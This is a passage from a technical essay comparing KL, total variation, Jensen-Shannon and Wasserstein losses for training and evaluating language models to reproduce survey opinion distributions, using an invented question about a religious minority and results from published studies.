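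*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) derives equivalent update formulas and proves that reverse KL can favour some views over others during training, even when the model can represent the target exactly. Suppose two minority views each have a 15% share of the target, and the model currently gives one 5% of the time and the other 1%. The forward slopes are −0.10 and −0.14, so forward KL gives the larger push to the rarer view. The reverse slopes are −0.065 and −0.029, so reverse KL gives the larger push to the view that the model already favours. If training with reverse KL stops soon afterwards, the rarer view will still lag behind the other.

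Reverse KL also corrects large overproduction faster. If the model gives D 40% of the time and keeps the other options in proportion, the slope for D is 0.32 under forward KL and 0.49 under reverse KL. This could help a developer whose starting model is much more prejudiced than the public. However, reverse KL would lower D only to 8%, and it would reduce an overproduced lawful view in the same way.

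Tajwar and colleagues see this fast movement of probability as an advantage because they want models to find highly rated answers quickly. For matching opinions, it has both benefits and drawbacks. All of these effects depend on how common a view is among people and in the model's answers, not on whether the view is harmful.

### KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Much of the mode-seeking debate is about a different use of KL, as the penalty in reinforcement learning for straying from the original model. Developers usually maximise

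Σ q(i) R(i) − β KL(q||π_ref)

where R(i) is the reward for answer i, π_ref is the original or "reference" model and β is the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues asked what answers a model would give if it solved this problem perfectly. Its distribution would be the RLHF optimum given earlier, without the raters' preference for familiar text:

q*(i) ∝ π_ref(i) exp(R(i)/β)

Training with this objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to q*. Whether the trained model is varied therefore depends mainly on whether q* is varied. In one of their examples, two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better-rewarded answer becomes 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as the other.

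Switching to a forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref||q), changes the optimum to

q*(i) = β π_ref(i) / (Λ − R(i))

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this distribution can also be concentrated. They prove, too, that for rewards in general, adding a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising forward KL to any fixed target, so developers can't assume that it will have the mode-covering effect.

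To compare the two penalties, we assume that the reference model already matches our survey and that raters slightly prefer A, so A gets a reward of 0.1 and every other answer gets zero.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 73.1% | 14.5% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 70.7% | 15.8% | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.0025% | 0.0014% | 0.0007% |
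| Forward KL, β = 0.01 | 95.2% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

When β is small, even a small preference for A makes everything else rare under both penalties. The direction still matters, since in the last row C is about a thousand times as common under the forward penalty as under the reverse penalty. But C and D shrink by the same factor in every row because they receive the same reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a reverse KL penalty the optimum gives every answer some probability, as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but it still holds when an answer's probability is 0.0014%, and a user would almost never see that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the practical problem more directly. It attributes the collapse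 to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as something that counteracts it and that developers have to tune carefully.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. They asked it for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured at the start. Under the formula, equal rewards should preserve the starting ratio between the two numbers, so this result is more extreme than predicted. Chance events during training probably also contributed.

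They then adjusted the rewards so that the optimum gave every good enough answer the same probability, and many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. Equal probabilities suit a request for random numbers but not a survey. If A, B and C all counted as good enough, this method would give them equal probabilities, although the public prefers A to C by more than three to one.

Other experiments do find that the direction matters. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and database queries. Penalties based on forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence preserved a wider range of solutions than the usual reverse KL penalty, and models trained with reverse KL could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. However, their method also applies the penalty only to problems that the starting model nearly always solves,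 so the direction may not explain the whole improvement. Their result is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' theory, since the forward penalty in our table also preserves more variety without preserving the original shares.

"Beyond Mode Collapse" attributes the problem more directly to reverse KL, but its own derivation suggests that the cause is the target, which in ordinary reinforcement learning is the single answer with the highest reward. Minimising forward KL to that target would give the same answer. The paper's method instead uses a target that spreads probability over several answers according to their rewards, and matches it using squared error rather than KL. Its modest gains on optimisation puzzles (a quality score of 43.9% compared with 40.1%) therefore can't show the effect of changing only the direction of KL.

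For opinion training, the choice of reference model matters at least as much as the direction of the KL divergence. If the reference model gives view C 0.1% of the time, a penalty for diverging from it helps keep C near 0.1%, even though 15% of people hold that view.

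## What changes with total variation or Jensen-Shannon distance?

A single zero probability can make either direction of KL infinite. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance always stay finite, which makes them convenient for scoring models. But when they are used as training losses, dropping a rare view increases the loss only slightly, and a model that has dropped one recovers it very slowly.

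### Two bounded measures

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Total variation distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of opinion simulation, defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. An event can be one answer or a set of answers, such as "C or D".

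Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m)

The midpoint m is half p and half q, so p/m and q/m can't exceed 2, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2 (0.693 with natural logarithms). Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is a metric, as is total variation. Unlike KL, both are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, so if a survey sample is within 0.05 of the population and a model is within 0.10 of the sample, the model is within 0.15 of the population.

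Papers use "JSD" for both the divergence and the distance, and they use different logarithm bases. The distance has a maximum of 1 with base-2 logarithms but 0.83 with natural ones, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

The next table applies the measures, with natural logarithms, to our invented question about a religious minority.

| Model's error | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | JS divergence | JS distance |
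|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D each six points too rare | 0.077 | 0.056 | 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.126 |
| D (no equal rights) never given | infinite | 0.083 | 0.08 | 0.029 | 0.169 |
| C (programmes end) never given | infinite | 0.163 | 0.15 | 0.055 | 0.235 |
| 5% of answers are a slur nobody used | 0.051 | infinite | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.133 |

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence are bounded, so a single zero can't dominate the loss. Suppose a developer averages the loss over 100 questions, and on one of them the model gives zero probability to an answer that a few respondents chose. The average forward KL is then infinite, regardless of the other 99 questions. But that question can add at most 0.01 to the average total variation and 0.007 to the average Jensen-Shannon divergence.

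Total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence penalise a model only lightly for dropping a rare view. If a model drops a view held by a share s of people and keeps the other answers in proportion, total variation rises by exactly s, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises by roughly 0.35s when s is small. A designer who wants to remove D might welcome this, but the penalty for dropping a lawful view held by 8% of people would be just as light.

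Jensen-Shannon gives more weight than total variation to a complete disappearance. By total variation, the model that never gives D (0.08) is better than the one that gives C and D too rarely (0.12). Jensen-Shannon reverses this order because it depends on the ratio between the two probabilities as well as the difference.

### Recovering a view that has almost vanished

Like KL, both measures are zero only when the model matches the survey exactly, and their slopes determine which views have recovered if training stops early. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the slope with respect to the logit of option i is

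½ q(i) × [log(q(i)/m(i)) − KL(q||m)]

For total variation, let O be the model's total probability on the answers it gives too often. The slope is −q(i) × O for an answer the model gives too rarely, and q(i) × (1 − O) for one it gives too often. All of these slopes are multiples of q(i), unlike forward KL's slope, q(i) − p(i).

In the table below, either C or D has become very rare and the other options keep their survey proportions.

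| Probability of the rare option | C, forward KL | C, JS divergence | D, JS divergence | C or D, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.140 | −0.0107 | −0.0076 | −0.0099 |
| 0.1% | −0.149 | −0.0022 | −0.0019 | −0.0010 |
| 0.01% | −0.150 | −0.0003 | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |

A developer can raise the learning rate to compensate for a slope that is small in every row, so the change from row to row matters more than the absolute numbers. As C falls from 1% to 0.01%, the push to restore it stays about the same under forward KL, but falls by a factor of about 32 under Jensen-Shannon and 100 under total variation.

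Another peculiarity of total variation is that its slope depends on whether the model gives an answer too rarely, but not on how far short the model falls. The slope is −0.073 when D is at 7.9%, which is almost exactly right, but only −0.0099 when D is at 1%. The push is therefore about seven times stronger when almost no correction is needed.

Models that are too limited to fit the survey also tend to lose views under these measures. In the previous section's example, a coin-toss model is fitted to a survey in which 45% of people hold each extreme of a five-point scale. The best fit by total variation gives the five answers 45%, 40%, 13%, 2% and 0.1%, which matches one extreme and gives the other almost no weight. The best fit by Jensen-Shannon puts about 87% on one extreme and nearly all the rest on the answer beside it. Both fits are closer to the one-sided result of reverse KL than to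 the centrist result of forward KL.

### Use as training losses

The main direct test of total variation as a loss for language models used ordinary text generation, not opinion surveys. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) wanted models to ignore bad training examples, such as summaries containing invented facts. They point out that forward KL pushes a model to cover every example regardless of quality, while total variation allows it to give poor examples zero probability. Their method improved translation, summarisation and long-text generation without reducing diversity. In a survey, however, an outlier may be a real person's dissenting opinion, which a model trained with total variation could also ignore.

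Their work also shows a problem with training on respondents one at a time. If a respondent chose A, the total variation between that answer and the model is 1 − q(A). Ji and colleagues prove that the average over respondents is an upper bound on the model's distance from the whole population, and they present minimising this average as a way to reduce that distance. Minimising it can fail badly when the public is divided. With our four shares, a model that matches the survey perfectly has an average of 0.648, while one that always answers A has an average of 0.5, the lowest possible. Total variation is therefore not a proper loss when applied to individual answers.

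Jensen-Shannon has a milder version of the same problem. A model trained with it on individual answers would settle at about 70% A, 24% B, 5.5% C and 0.4% D. A developer who wants to use either measure should instead train the model on each question's full survey shares.

Ji and colleagues don't use the upper bound directly, because they recognise that single examples are a noisy substitute when many continuations are plausible. They multiply the cross-entropy for each token by a weight:

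q(w) / (γ + (1 − γ) q(w))

where w is the correct token and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 every weight is 1, which is ordinary cross-entropy, and larger values of γ reduce the weight of tokens the model considers unlikely. They also set a minimum weight to help early in training. Without that minimum, γ = 0.1 would turn our survey shares into 61% A, 28% B, 11% C and 0.4% D. Even this modest setting nearly eliminates D, but it also takes more than a quarter of C's share.

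There is little evidence on using either measure as a direct loss for survey shares. *Learning to vary* (2025) does something similar, fine-tuning GPT-2 and Mistral-7B on passages for which about 40 people each predicted the next word, but it uses total variation to score the results rather than to train the models. Jensen-Shannon has served as a penalty for moving away from the original model, as described earlier, and as a reward in reinforcement learning.

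### What a low KL guarantees

A developer may train with forward KL and report total variation. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p||q)/2)

Skobelev and colleagues use total variation to prove the limit on lost variety described in the previous section. They first show that total variation, measured on pairs of answers, limits the gap in how often two answers match. They then apply Pinsker's inequality to replace total variation with KL.

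The inequality also limits the error on each answer, since no single share can be off by more than the total variation. But this limit is loose for small shares. If forward KL is 0.01, total variation is at most 0.071. The model must then give C at least 7.9% of the time, about half its true share, and D at least 0.9% of the time. The inequality guarantees no minimum for a view held by 5% of people.

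Forward KL itself protects rare views better than this. Its formula implies that a model with a forward KL of 0.01 gives D at least 4.7% of the time. Converting to total variation with Pinsker's inequality loses this protection. The inequality also doesn't let us bound forward KL from total variation, because a model with a total variation of only 0.05 may have dropped a 5% view completely, which makes forward KL infinite.

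### Why benchmarks use them

Benchmarks avoid KL mainly because zeros are common in survey data. Meister and colleagues explain that sometimes no respondent picks an answer, and that a model stating percentages or writing out 30 answers may give an option zero. They chose total variation because it stays finite and is easy to interpret. In their example, people choose three answers 60%, 35% and 5% of the time, and a model gives them 60%, 40% and 0%. KL is infinite and total variation is 0.05, which they take as showing that the distributions are very similar. For most purposes they are, but the model gives no probability to the third answer, which 5% of people chose.

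Durmus and colleagues score GlobalOpinionQA by 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over questions. They don't argue for this choice and say their method would work with other measures. An earlier paper on human disagreement, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), justifies using the distance on the grounds that it is a metric and, unlike KL, is symmetric and bounded. *Demographic Pluralism* adds that Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so it applies to every question in the collection. Total variation also ignores order, because it is the Wasserstein distance when all answers are equally far apart.

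The choice between total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance may not matter much for ranking models. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used both to compare models' labels with human ones, and the rankings were the same apart from ties. An ensemble matched the human labels better than each of four individual models on both measures, but slightly less well than two groups of humans matched each other.

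Averaging across questions hides missing minority views under either measure. Suppose every question on a benchmark has one answer chosen by 8% of people, and a model never gives that answer but gives the others in the right proportions to one another. Its average total variation is 0.08. The best model in Meister and colleagues' comparison scored 0.226, and 30 random draws from the true human distribution scored 0.115. The hypothetical model would therefore look better than both, despite missing a minority view on every question.

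### A score for the less popular answers

*Demographic Pluralism* tries to measure this loss directly. It defines "majority-default collapse" as concentrating probability on one answer when people give substantial support to others. It counts a question in a given country as having no clear majority if no answer exceeds 60%. This applies to 56.8% of cases in GlobalOpinionQA and 41.8% of those in VITAL, its subset of questions about health and the environment. With a 55% cutoff, the figures are 46.3% and 30.5%, and with a 65% cutoff, they are 66.0% and 52.3%.

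The paper's tail score, TailJSD, removes the most popular human answer, rescales the remaining probabilities in both distributions to sum to one, and computes the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions. The proposed method needs no training on survey answers. It prompts a model to answer from several perspectives within each of many demographic groups, then averages the resulting probabilities of the answer letters. The table shows results with Mistral-7B on questions without a clear majority. Lower scores are better.

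| Method | GlobalOpinionQA, all answers | GlobalOpinionQA, tail | VITAL, all answers | VITAL, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming only the country | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Averaging models tuned on different communities | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The improvement is consistent but usually modest. It was large, for example, on a question that asked Pakistanis whether protecting the environment should take priority over growth and jobs. About 39% disagreed. The new method raised the predicted share for the two disagreeing answers to 40%, from 22% when only the country was named, and reduced the overall distance from 0.169 to 0.019.

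The tail comparison leaves out one of the paper's baselines, a model fine-tuned on survey shares with a KL loss, so we can't tell from it whether prompting or training preserves minority views better. With Mistral-7B, the fine-tuned baseline had a lower overall distance on new questions than Demographic Pluralism (0.217 against 0.292), but it did worse with the other three models.

Rescaling also removes information about the size of the tail. A model that answers A 99% of the time and divides the last 1% among B, C and D in the right proportions gets a perfect tail score of 0, so developers need to read the tail score alongside the overall distance. The tail score also penalises a model for leaving out any unpopular answer. On our question it is 0.34 for a model that never gives C and 0.24 for one that never gives D, so a designer who deliberately suppresses D would have to exclude D before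 using the score to check on C.

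## When should the order of the answer options count?

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance ignore the order of the answers. If no respondents chose "agree" or "strongly disagree", both measures give a model the same error for turning "strongly agree" into either one. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, penalises the change to "strongly disagree" more. This suits many survey questions, but it also lets a model replace an extreme view with the answer next to it for a very small penalty.

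### Moving probability along a scale

The Wasserstein distance is the least total cost of rearranging the model's probabilities until they match the survey. Moving probability from one answer to another costs the amount moved times the distance between the two answers:

W(p, q) = the minimum of Σ γ(i, j) d(i, j) over all plans γ that turn q into p

Here γ(i, j) is the amount of probability the plan moves from option i to option j, and d(i, j) is the distance between them. The table of these distances is called the ground metric. The full name is the 1-Wasserstein distance, because the distances in the sum are not squared.

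If the options lie on a line, we don't have to search for the best plan. Suppose 56% of the model's answers fall to the left of some boundary between two options, compared with 50% of the survey's. At least six percentage points must then cross that boundary. The best plan moves no more than the necessary amount across each boundary, so the distance is the sum of these amounts. With F for the cumulative share (the share of answers at or before an option) and one unit between neighbours, it is:

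W(p, q) = Σ |F_q(k) − F_p(k)|, summed over the boundaries k

The table applies this to our invented question about a religious minority, using the earlier model that picks the four options 56%, 33%, 9% and 2% of the time, respectively.

| Boundary | Survey share before it | Model share before it | Must cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Between B and C | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
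| Between C and D | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.24 |

One plan with this cost moves six points one step, from B to C, and six points three steps, from A to D.

### A score between 0 and 1

Longer scales allow larger distances, so researchers usually divide by the length of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues number the options from 1 to N and define a model's alignment with a population as the average over questions of:

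1 − W(p, q)/(N − 1)

The model in the table scores 1 − 0.24/3, or 0.92. To explain why they prefer this score to KL or total variation, they imagine a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". KL is infinite and total variation is 1 for both models, but their alignment scores on a four-point scale are 0.67 and 0.

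Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, make the same argument and call the score the standard metric in the field. That slightly overstates its use, since the benchmarks in the previous section use total variation or Jensen-Shannon distance. *Emulate or Estimate?* reports both total variation and Wasserstein distance, which seems better practice.

### Choosing the ground metric

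The survey doesn't specify how far apart the answers are, so someone has to decide. Numbering the options 1 to 4 makes every gap equal. In our question, A, B and C differ only on money for programmes, while D denies the group equal rights. Few people would say that the gap between C and D is the same size as the gap between A and B.

*ChronoCulture* (2026), a study of how well models track cultural change, gives a distance formula that allows unequal gaps. It multiplies the amount crossing each boundary by the gap there and divides the total by the full length of the scale. Suppose we put A, B and C at 1, 2 and 3 but D at 6. Turning all of D's 8% into C then gives a distance of 0.048, up from 0.027 with equal gaps. However, lengthening the scale shrinks the distance for other errors. Turning all of C's 15% into B, which erases the lawful view that the programmes should end, now gives 0.03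 instead of 0.05.

A larger gap also increases the penalty for underproducing D as much as the penalty for overproducing it, because a ground metric is symmetric. A designer who objects only to overproduction would need a ground distance that depends on the direction in which probability moves.

Some questions have answer options with no natural order. If a poll asks whether the government's top priority should be health, schools, defence or roads, numbering the options makes "roads" three times as far from "health" as "schools" is, just because of the order in which the pollster listed them. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Santurkar and colleagues' coding gives every substantive option a position, whatever its meaning. The paper combines Wasserstein distance with Jensen-Shannon distance to balance the two. Total variation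 is a simpler choice for unordered options because it puts every pair of different answers at distance 1.

Santurkar and colleagues place answers such as "neither" in the middle of the scale, so "very good" becomes 1, "neither good nor bad" 1.5 and "very bad" 2. Taken literally, their formula then divides by 2, although the longest possible move is 1. Even the worst model therefore scores 0.5 on that question. Dividing by the length of the scale, as *ChronoCulture* does, avoids this problem.

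"Don't know" answers and refusals are even harder to place in an order, because someone who declines to answer has not taken a middle position. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out and compare refusal rates separately. *MetaPersona* (2026), a study that simulates survey respondents, drops "unsure" answers to a question about attitudes to AI before computing its scores. A model that never answers "unsure" can still get a perfect score this way, even if 20% of people are unsure.

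Another solution is to give "don't know" a fixed distance from every other answer. That distance has to be at least half the length of the scale, since otherwise going through "don't know" would be shorter than going directly from one end to the other. The cumulative formula no longer applies, but with so few options a computer can easily find the optimal transport plan.

### How an extreme view can vanish

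The next table shows what several errors cost on our question with equal gaps. In each row the model otherwise matches the survey.

| Error | Total variation | Wasserstein | Wasserstein divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of D's 8% becomes C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.027 |
| All of D's 8% becomes A | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| D's 8% is spread over A, B and C in proportion | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.063 |
| All of C's 15% becomes B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
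| Eight points of C become D | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.027 |

A model can therefore have an alignment score of 0.973 if it never denies the minority equal rights, or if it does so twice as often as the public, as the last row shows. Such errors lower the score even less on longer scales, because moving a share s of the answers by one step lowers it by s/(N − 1). On an 11-point scale, the score can fall by as little as 0.008 when a model never gives an extreme answer that 8% of people chose.

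The complete loss of D produces a distance of 0.027, which is smaller than the average random variation in the surveys themselves. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, repeatedly resampled the respondents in 22 American demographic groups and measured the Wasserstein distance between each new sample and the original. The average distance on OpinionQA was 0.031.

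This comparison is fair only if both numbers are normalised, and the formula Suh and colleagues print does not divide by N − 1. Their other results suggest that they did divide. They report that an even split over the options is 0.178 away from human answers on average. Without the division, the Wasserstein distance on a numbered scale is at least as large as total variation, except on questions with a half-step option such as "neither". Meister and colleagues found a total variation of 0.363 for an even split, on questions partly drawn from the same collection, so 0.178 is hard to explain without normalisation. If Suh and colleagues did not normalise, the right number to compare with 0.031 would be 0.08, and the loss of D would stand out.

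The sampling noise also varies widely between groups, from 0.012 for white Americans to 0.089 for Muslims, of whom the polls include few. It exceeds 0.027 in eight of the 22 groups. For the other 14, losing D on every question would push a model's distance above the noise, but the score would not show which answer was missing. Checking D's share directly is much more sensitive. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, an 8% share has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a model that never gives D is obviously wrong.

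### Training with an ordinal loss

Developers can also use the Wasserstein distance as a training loss. For the logit of option i, the slope is

q(i) × [g(i) − Σ q(j) g(j)]

where g(i) counts the boundaries after option i at which the model's cumulative share is too high, minus those at which it is too low. As with total variation, the slope shrinks with q(i) and ignores the size of each error. If D falls from 1% to 0.01% and the other options keep their proportions, the slope for D shrinks from −0.024 to −0.0002.

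Training with the Wasserstein distance can also start by lowering answers that already have the right probability. Suppose the model gives D 1% of the time and C 22%, with A and B exactly right. Forward KL raises D's logit and lowers C's. The Wasserstein slope also raises D's logit, but it lowers those of A, B and C in proportion to their probabilities. A's logit falls the most, although A's probability was already right, and later steps have to correct this.

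Training on one respondent at a time fails much as it does with total variation, except that the model learns to give the median answer instead of the most common one. In our survey exactly half of people choose A, so A and B are both medians. A model that gives only these two answers has an average distance of 0.81 from individual respondents, compared with 1.00 for a model that matches the survey perfectly. Training would therefore remove both the lawful dissent and the prejudice from the model's answers.

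Squaring the difference at each boundary before summing solves this. The squared version is a proper loss even on individual answers, and its gradient shrinks smoothly as each cumulative share approaches the target. But squaring gives small errors even less weight relative to large ones. Turning D into C now gives a loss of 0.0064, while moving 20 points from A to B gives 0.04, which is about six times as much instead of 2.5 times. Squaring the distances between options, as the 2-Wasserstein distance does before taking a root, also penalises short moves less relative to long ones. With squared distances, the penalty for turning D into A is nine times the penalty for turning D into C.

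A smoothed version of the cost is useful when the options don't lie on a line. It subtracts a multiple of the moving plan's entropy, which favours plans that spread probability widely and gives a smooth gradient for any ground metric. However, smoothing also shifts the optimum away from the respondents' distribution. With a multiple of 0.5, the model that minimises the smoothed cost on our question gives 46.3% A, 28.5% B, 16.2% C and 9.0% D, so it expresses the prejudice slightly more often than respondents do. Developers can remove this bias by subtracting half of each distribution's smoothed cost to itself.

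Cumulative cross-entropy takes the order of the options into account and still penalises a model for dropping an extreme answer. It treats each boundary on the scale as a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the answer lies beyond C, and adds up the cross-entropies. The last of these is infinite if the model never gives D, and its slope stays close to −0.08 when D is rare, as under forward KL. This protects only the ends of the scale, since moving all of C's probability to B adds only 0.11 to the loss, whereas forward KL would be infinite.

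### Results on ratings and surveys

Most of the recent experiments with ordinal losses use ratings of text, not opinion polls. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to predict people's ratings of comments for offensiveness, hate speech and toxicity. They compared the Wasserstein distance, the same loss with an extra penalty on the average rating, cumulative cross-entropy and KL. The choice of loss made little difference to how well the models predicted which comments people would disagree about. For hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.454 with the Wasserstein distance and 0.445 with KL. For toxicity, the Wasserstein distance again had a slightly higher correlation (0.307 against 0.298), but KL had a smaller squared error in predicting the variance (1.061 against 1.179).

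They also measured how far raters split into opposing camps, using an index that equals 1 when half the raters choose the low end of the scale and half choose the high end. The models often underestimated this split on the comments where it was largest. These comments resemble survey questions with a substantial group at each extreme, so an ordinal loss does not guarantee that a model will represent both groups.

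Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on ratings of sarcasm and of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On the six-point sarcasm scale, training on the Wasserstein distance gave a test distance of 0.800, compared with 0.831 for a cumulative version of Jensen-Shannon. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the test also measured Wasserstein distance. They suspected that cumulative losses let small errors spread to neighbouring labels and blur the distribution. They hoped to correct this by averaging the predictions with those of a model trained on mean absolute error, but the results barely changed.

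Studies on real survey data give little evidence that an ordinal loss helps. Suh and colleagues reached similar Wasserstein distances whether they trained on KL or on the Wasserstein distance. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found KL the most effective of four losses for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the Wasserstein loss scored lowest in all five comparisons.

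### Where suppressed probability goes

An ordinal loss also affects where probability moves when a designer deliberately limits how often a model expresses a view. Suppose the model may give D at most 1% of the time and otherwise has to match the survey as closely as possible. The seven percentage points taken from D must be added to the other answers.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
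| Survey | 50% | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| Forward or reverse KL | 53.8% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 1% |
| Wasserstein | 50% | 27% | 22% | 1% |

Minimising KL in either direction divides the seven points among the other options in proportion. Total variation is the same however the model divides them. Minimising the Wasserstein distance puts all seven on C, because C is the nearest option. The squared version and cumulative cross-entropy do the same.

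One argument for this result is that respondents who would deny the group equal rights would probably choose C if D were unavailable, so the model keeps the overall balance between sympathy and hostility towards the group. But the model also chooses C, a lawful position on public spending, almost 50% more often than the public does, which overstates how many people hold that view.

The effect is more troubling when the neighbouring answer is a milder form of the same prejudice. Suppose that 6% of people strongly agree that the group should have fewer rights and 12% somewhat agree. If the designer limits only "strongly agree" to 1%, a model trained with the Wasserstein distance will answer "somewhat agree" 17% of the time, so total agreement stays at 18%, whereas under KL it would fall to 13.6%.

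The designer can avoid this by labelling both answers as harmful. In our original question, where C is legitimate, the designer can instead take D off the line and put it three units from each of the other options. Moving probability from D to C then adds as much to the divergence as moving it to A, and removing all of D's probability adds 0.08 after normalisation, the same as under total variation.

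## How closely do models trained on survey data match the population, and does the loss matter?

Training a language model on survey answers brings its answers much closer to the population's, but the remaining gap is larger than sampling error would explain. There is far less evidence on which loss to use, because researchers have compared few of them on opinion data. So far, what the model learns to imitate has mattered more than the choice of loss.

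### Training on the answers of many groups

Suh and colleagues assembled SubPOP, a data set of 3,362 survey questions. They trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and tested them on 133 from the General Social Survey, NORC's long-running US survey. Each question has answer shares for up to 22 groups, such as Republicans or people who did not finish high school, for a total of about 70,000 sets of answer shares. The prompt names a group, and the loss is the forward KL from that group's shares to the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters.

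They also tested the models on about 500 contentious OpinionQA questions left out of training. The table gives average Wasserstein distances, where lower is better, and compares each trained model with the best result they got by prompting alone.

| Test and method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, prompting | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
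| OpinionQA, after training | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, prompting | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, after training | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Suh and colleagues say training cuts the distance between the models and the survey on OpinionQA by 32 to 46%, but the distances they report give a reduction of 32 to 40%. The smallest model after training matches the survey more closely than the largest one without it. All four trained models are still about three times as far from the survey as sampling noise alone would put them.

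The gains carried over to groups that were missing from the training data. SubPOP's training set has no age groups, for example, but training still closed about 45% of the gap between prompting and sampling noise for age groups, compared with 47% for the groups in the training set. More data helped with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78% of the improvement, and by extrapolation Mistral would need 25 times the full set to reach a distance of 0.07.

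### KL against Wasserstein, and the choice of target

Suh and colleagues compared two losses, forward KL and the Wasserstein distance, by training Llama 2 7B with each on 90% of OpinionQA and validating it on the rest. Both versions ended at similar Wasserstein distances, but the one trained on Wasserstein had a higher KL. The researchers attribute this to KL penalising very low probabilities, which can change without much effect on the overall shape of the distribution.

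This can happen with our invented question about a religious minority. Suppose one model moves eight percentage points from A to B, while another moves nearly all of D's share to C and leaves D at 0.01%. The normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.027 for both. Forward KL is 0.017 for the first model and 0.47 for the second, because the second almost never gives an answer that 8% of people chose. The higher KL in the experiment may mean that the Wasserstein-trained model neglected rare answers, but we can't confirm this from the published curves because they are averages over questions.

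Changing the target had a much larger effect than changing the loss. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on each group's most common answer, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than prompting. Training on the share of each group that chose each answer reduced the distance to 0.106.

They also tried copying each question 50 or 100 times, with answers in proportion to the shares, and got 0.110 and 0.107. They argue that the explicit shares are better by more than rounding error, but they also estimate that rounding accounts for up to 0.01 with 50 copies and 0.005 with 100. The copies therefore seem to work about as well, except for very rare answers. With 50 copies, an answer that fewer than 1% of people choose rounds to zero in the target.

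### Why temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature can also remedy one-sided probabilities, and it takes less compute than training. Jo compared it with cross-entropy training on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using 70% of OpinionQA's questions for training and 15% for testing.

| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
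| A separate temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, test questions | 0.13 |

The third method looks best, but it sets each question's temperature using the survey answers to that same question, so a developer can't use it for questions that nobody has polled. The fine-tuned model wasn't trained on the test questions, but it did almost as well on them as on its training questions (0.12).

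Temperature also can't correct the wrong order of options. It divides every logit by the same positive number, so the option with the larger logit stays more likely. If a model gives C, the lawful view that the programmes should end, 8% of the time and D, the denial of equal rights, 15% of the time, D stays more common than C at every temperature. If the model has all four options in reverse order, raising the temperature can at best bring them close to an even split, which gives D 25%. Fine-tuning can change each logit separately, so it can put C above D.

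### Does training restore variety?

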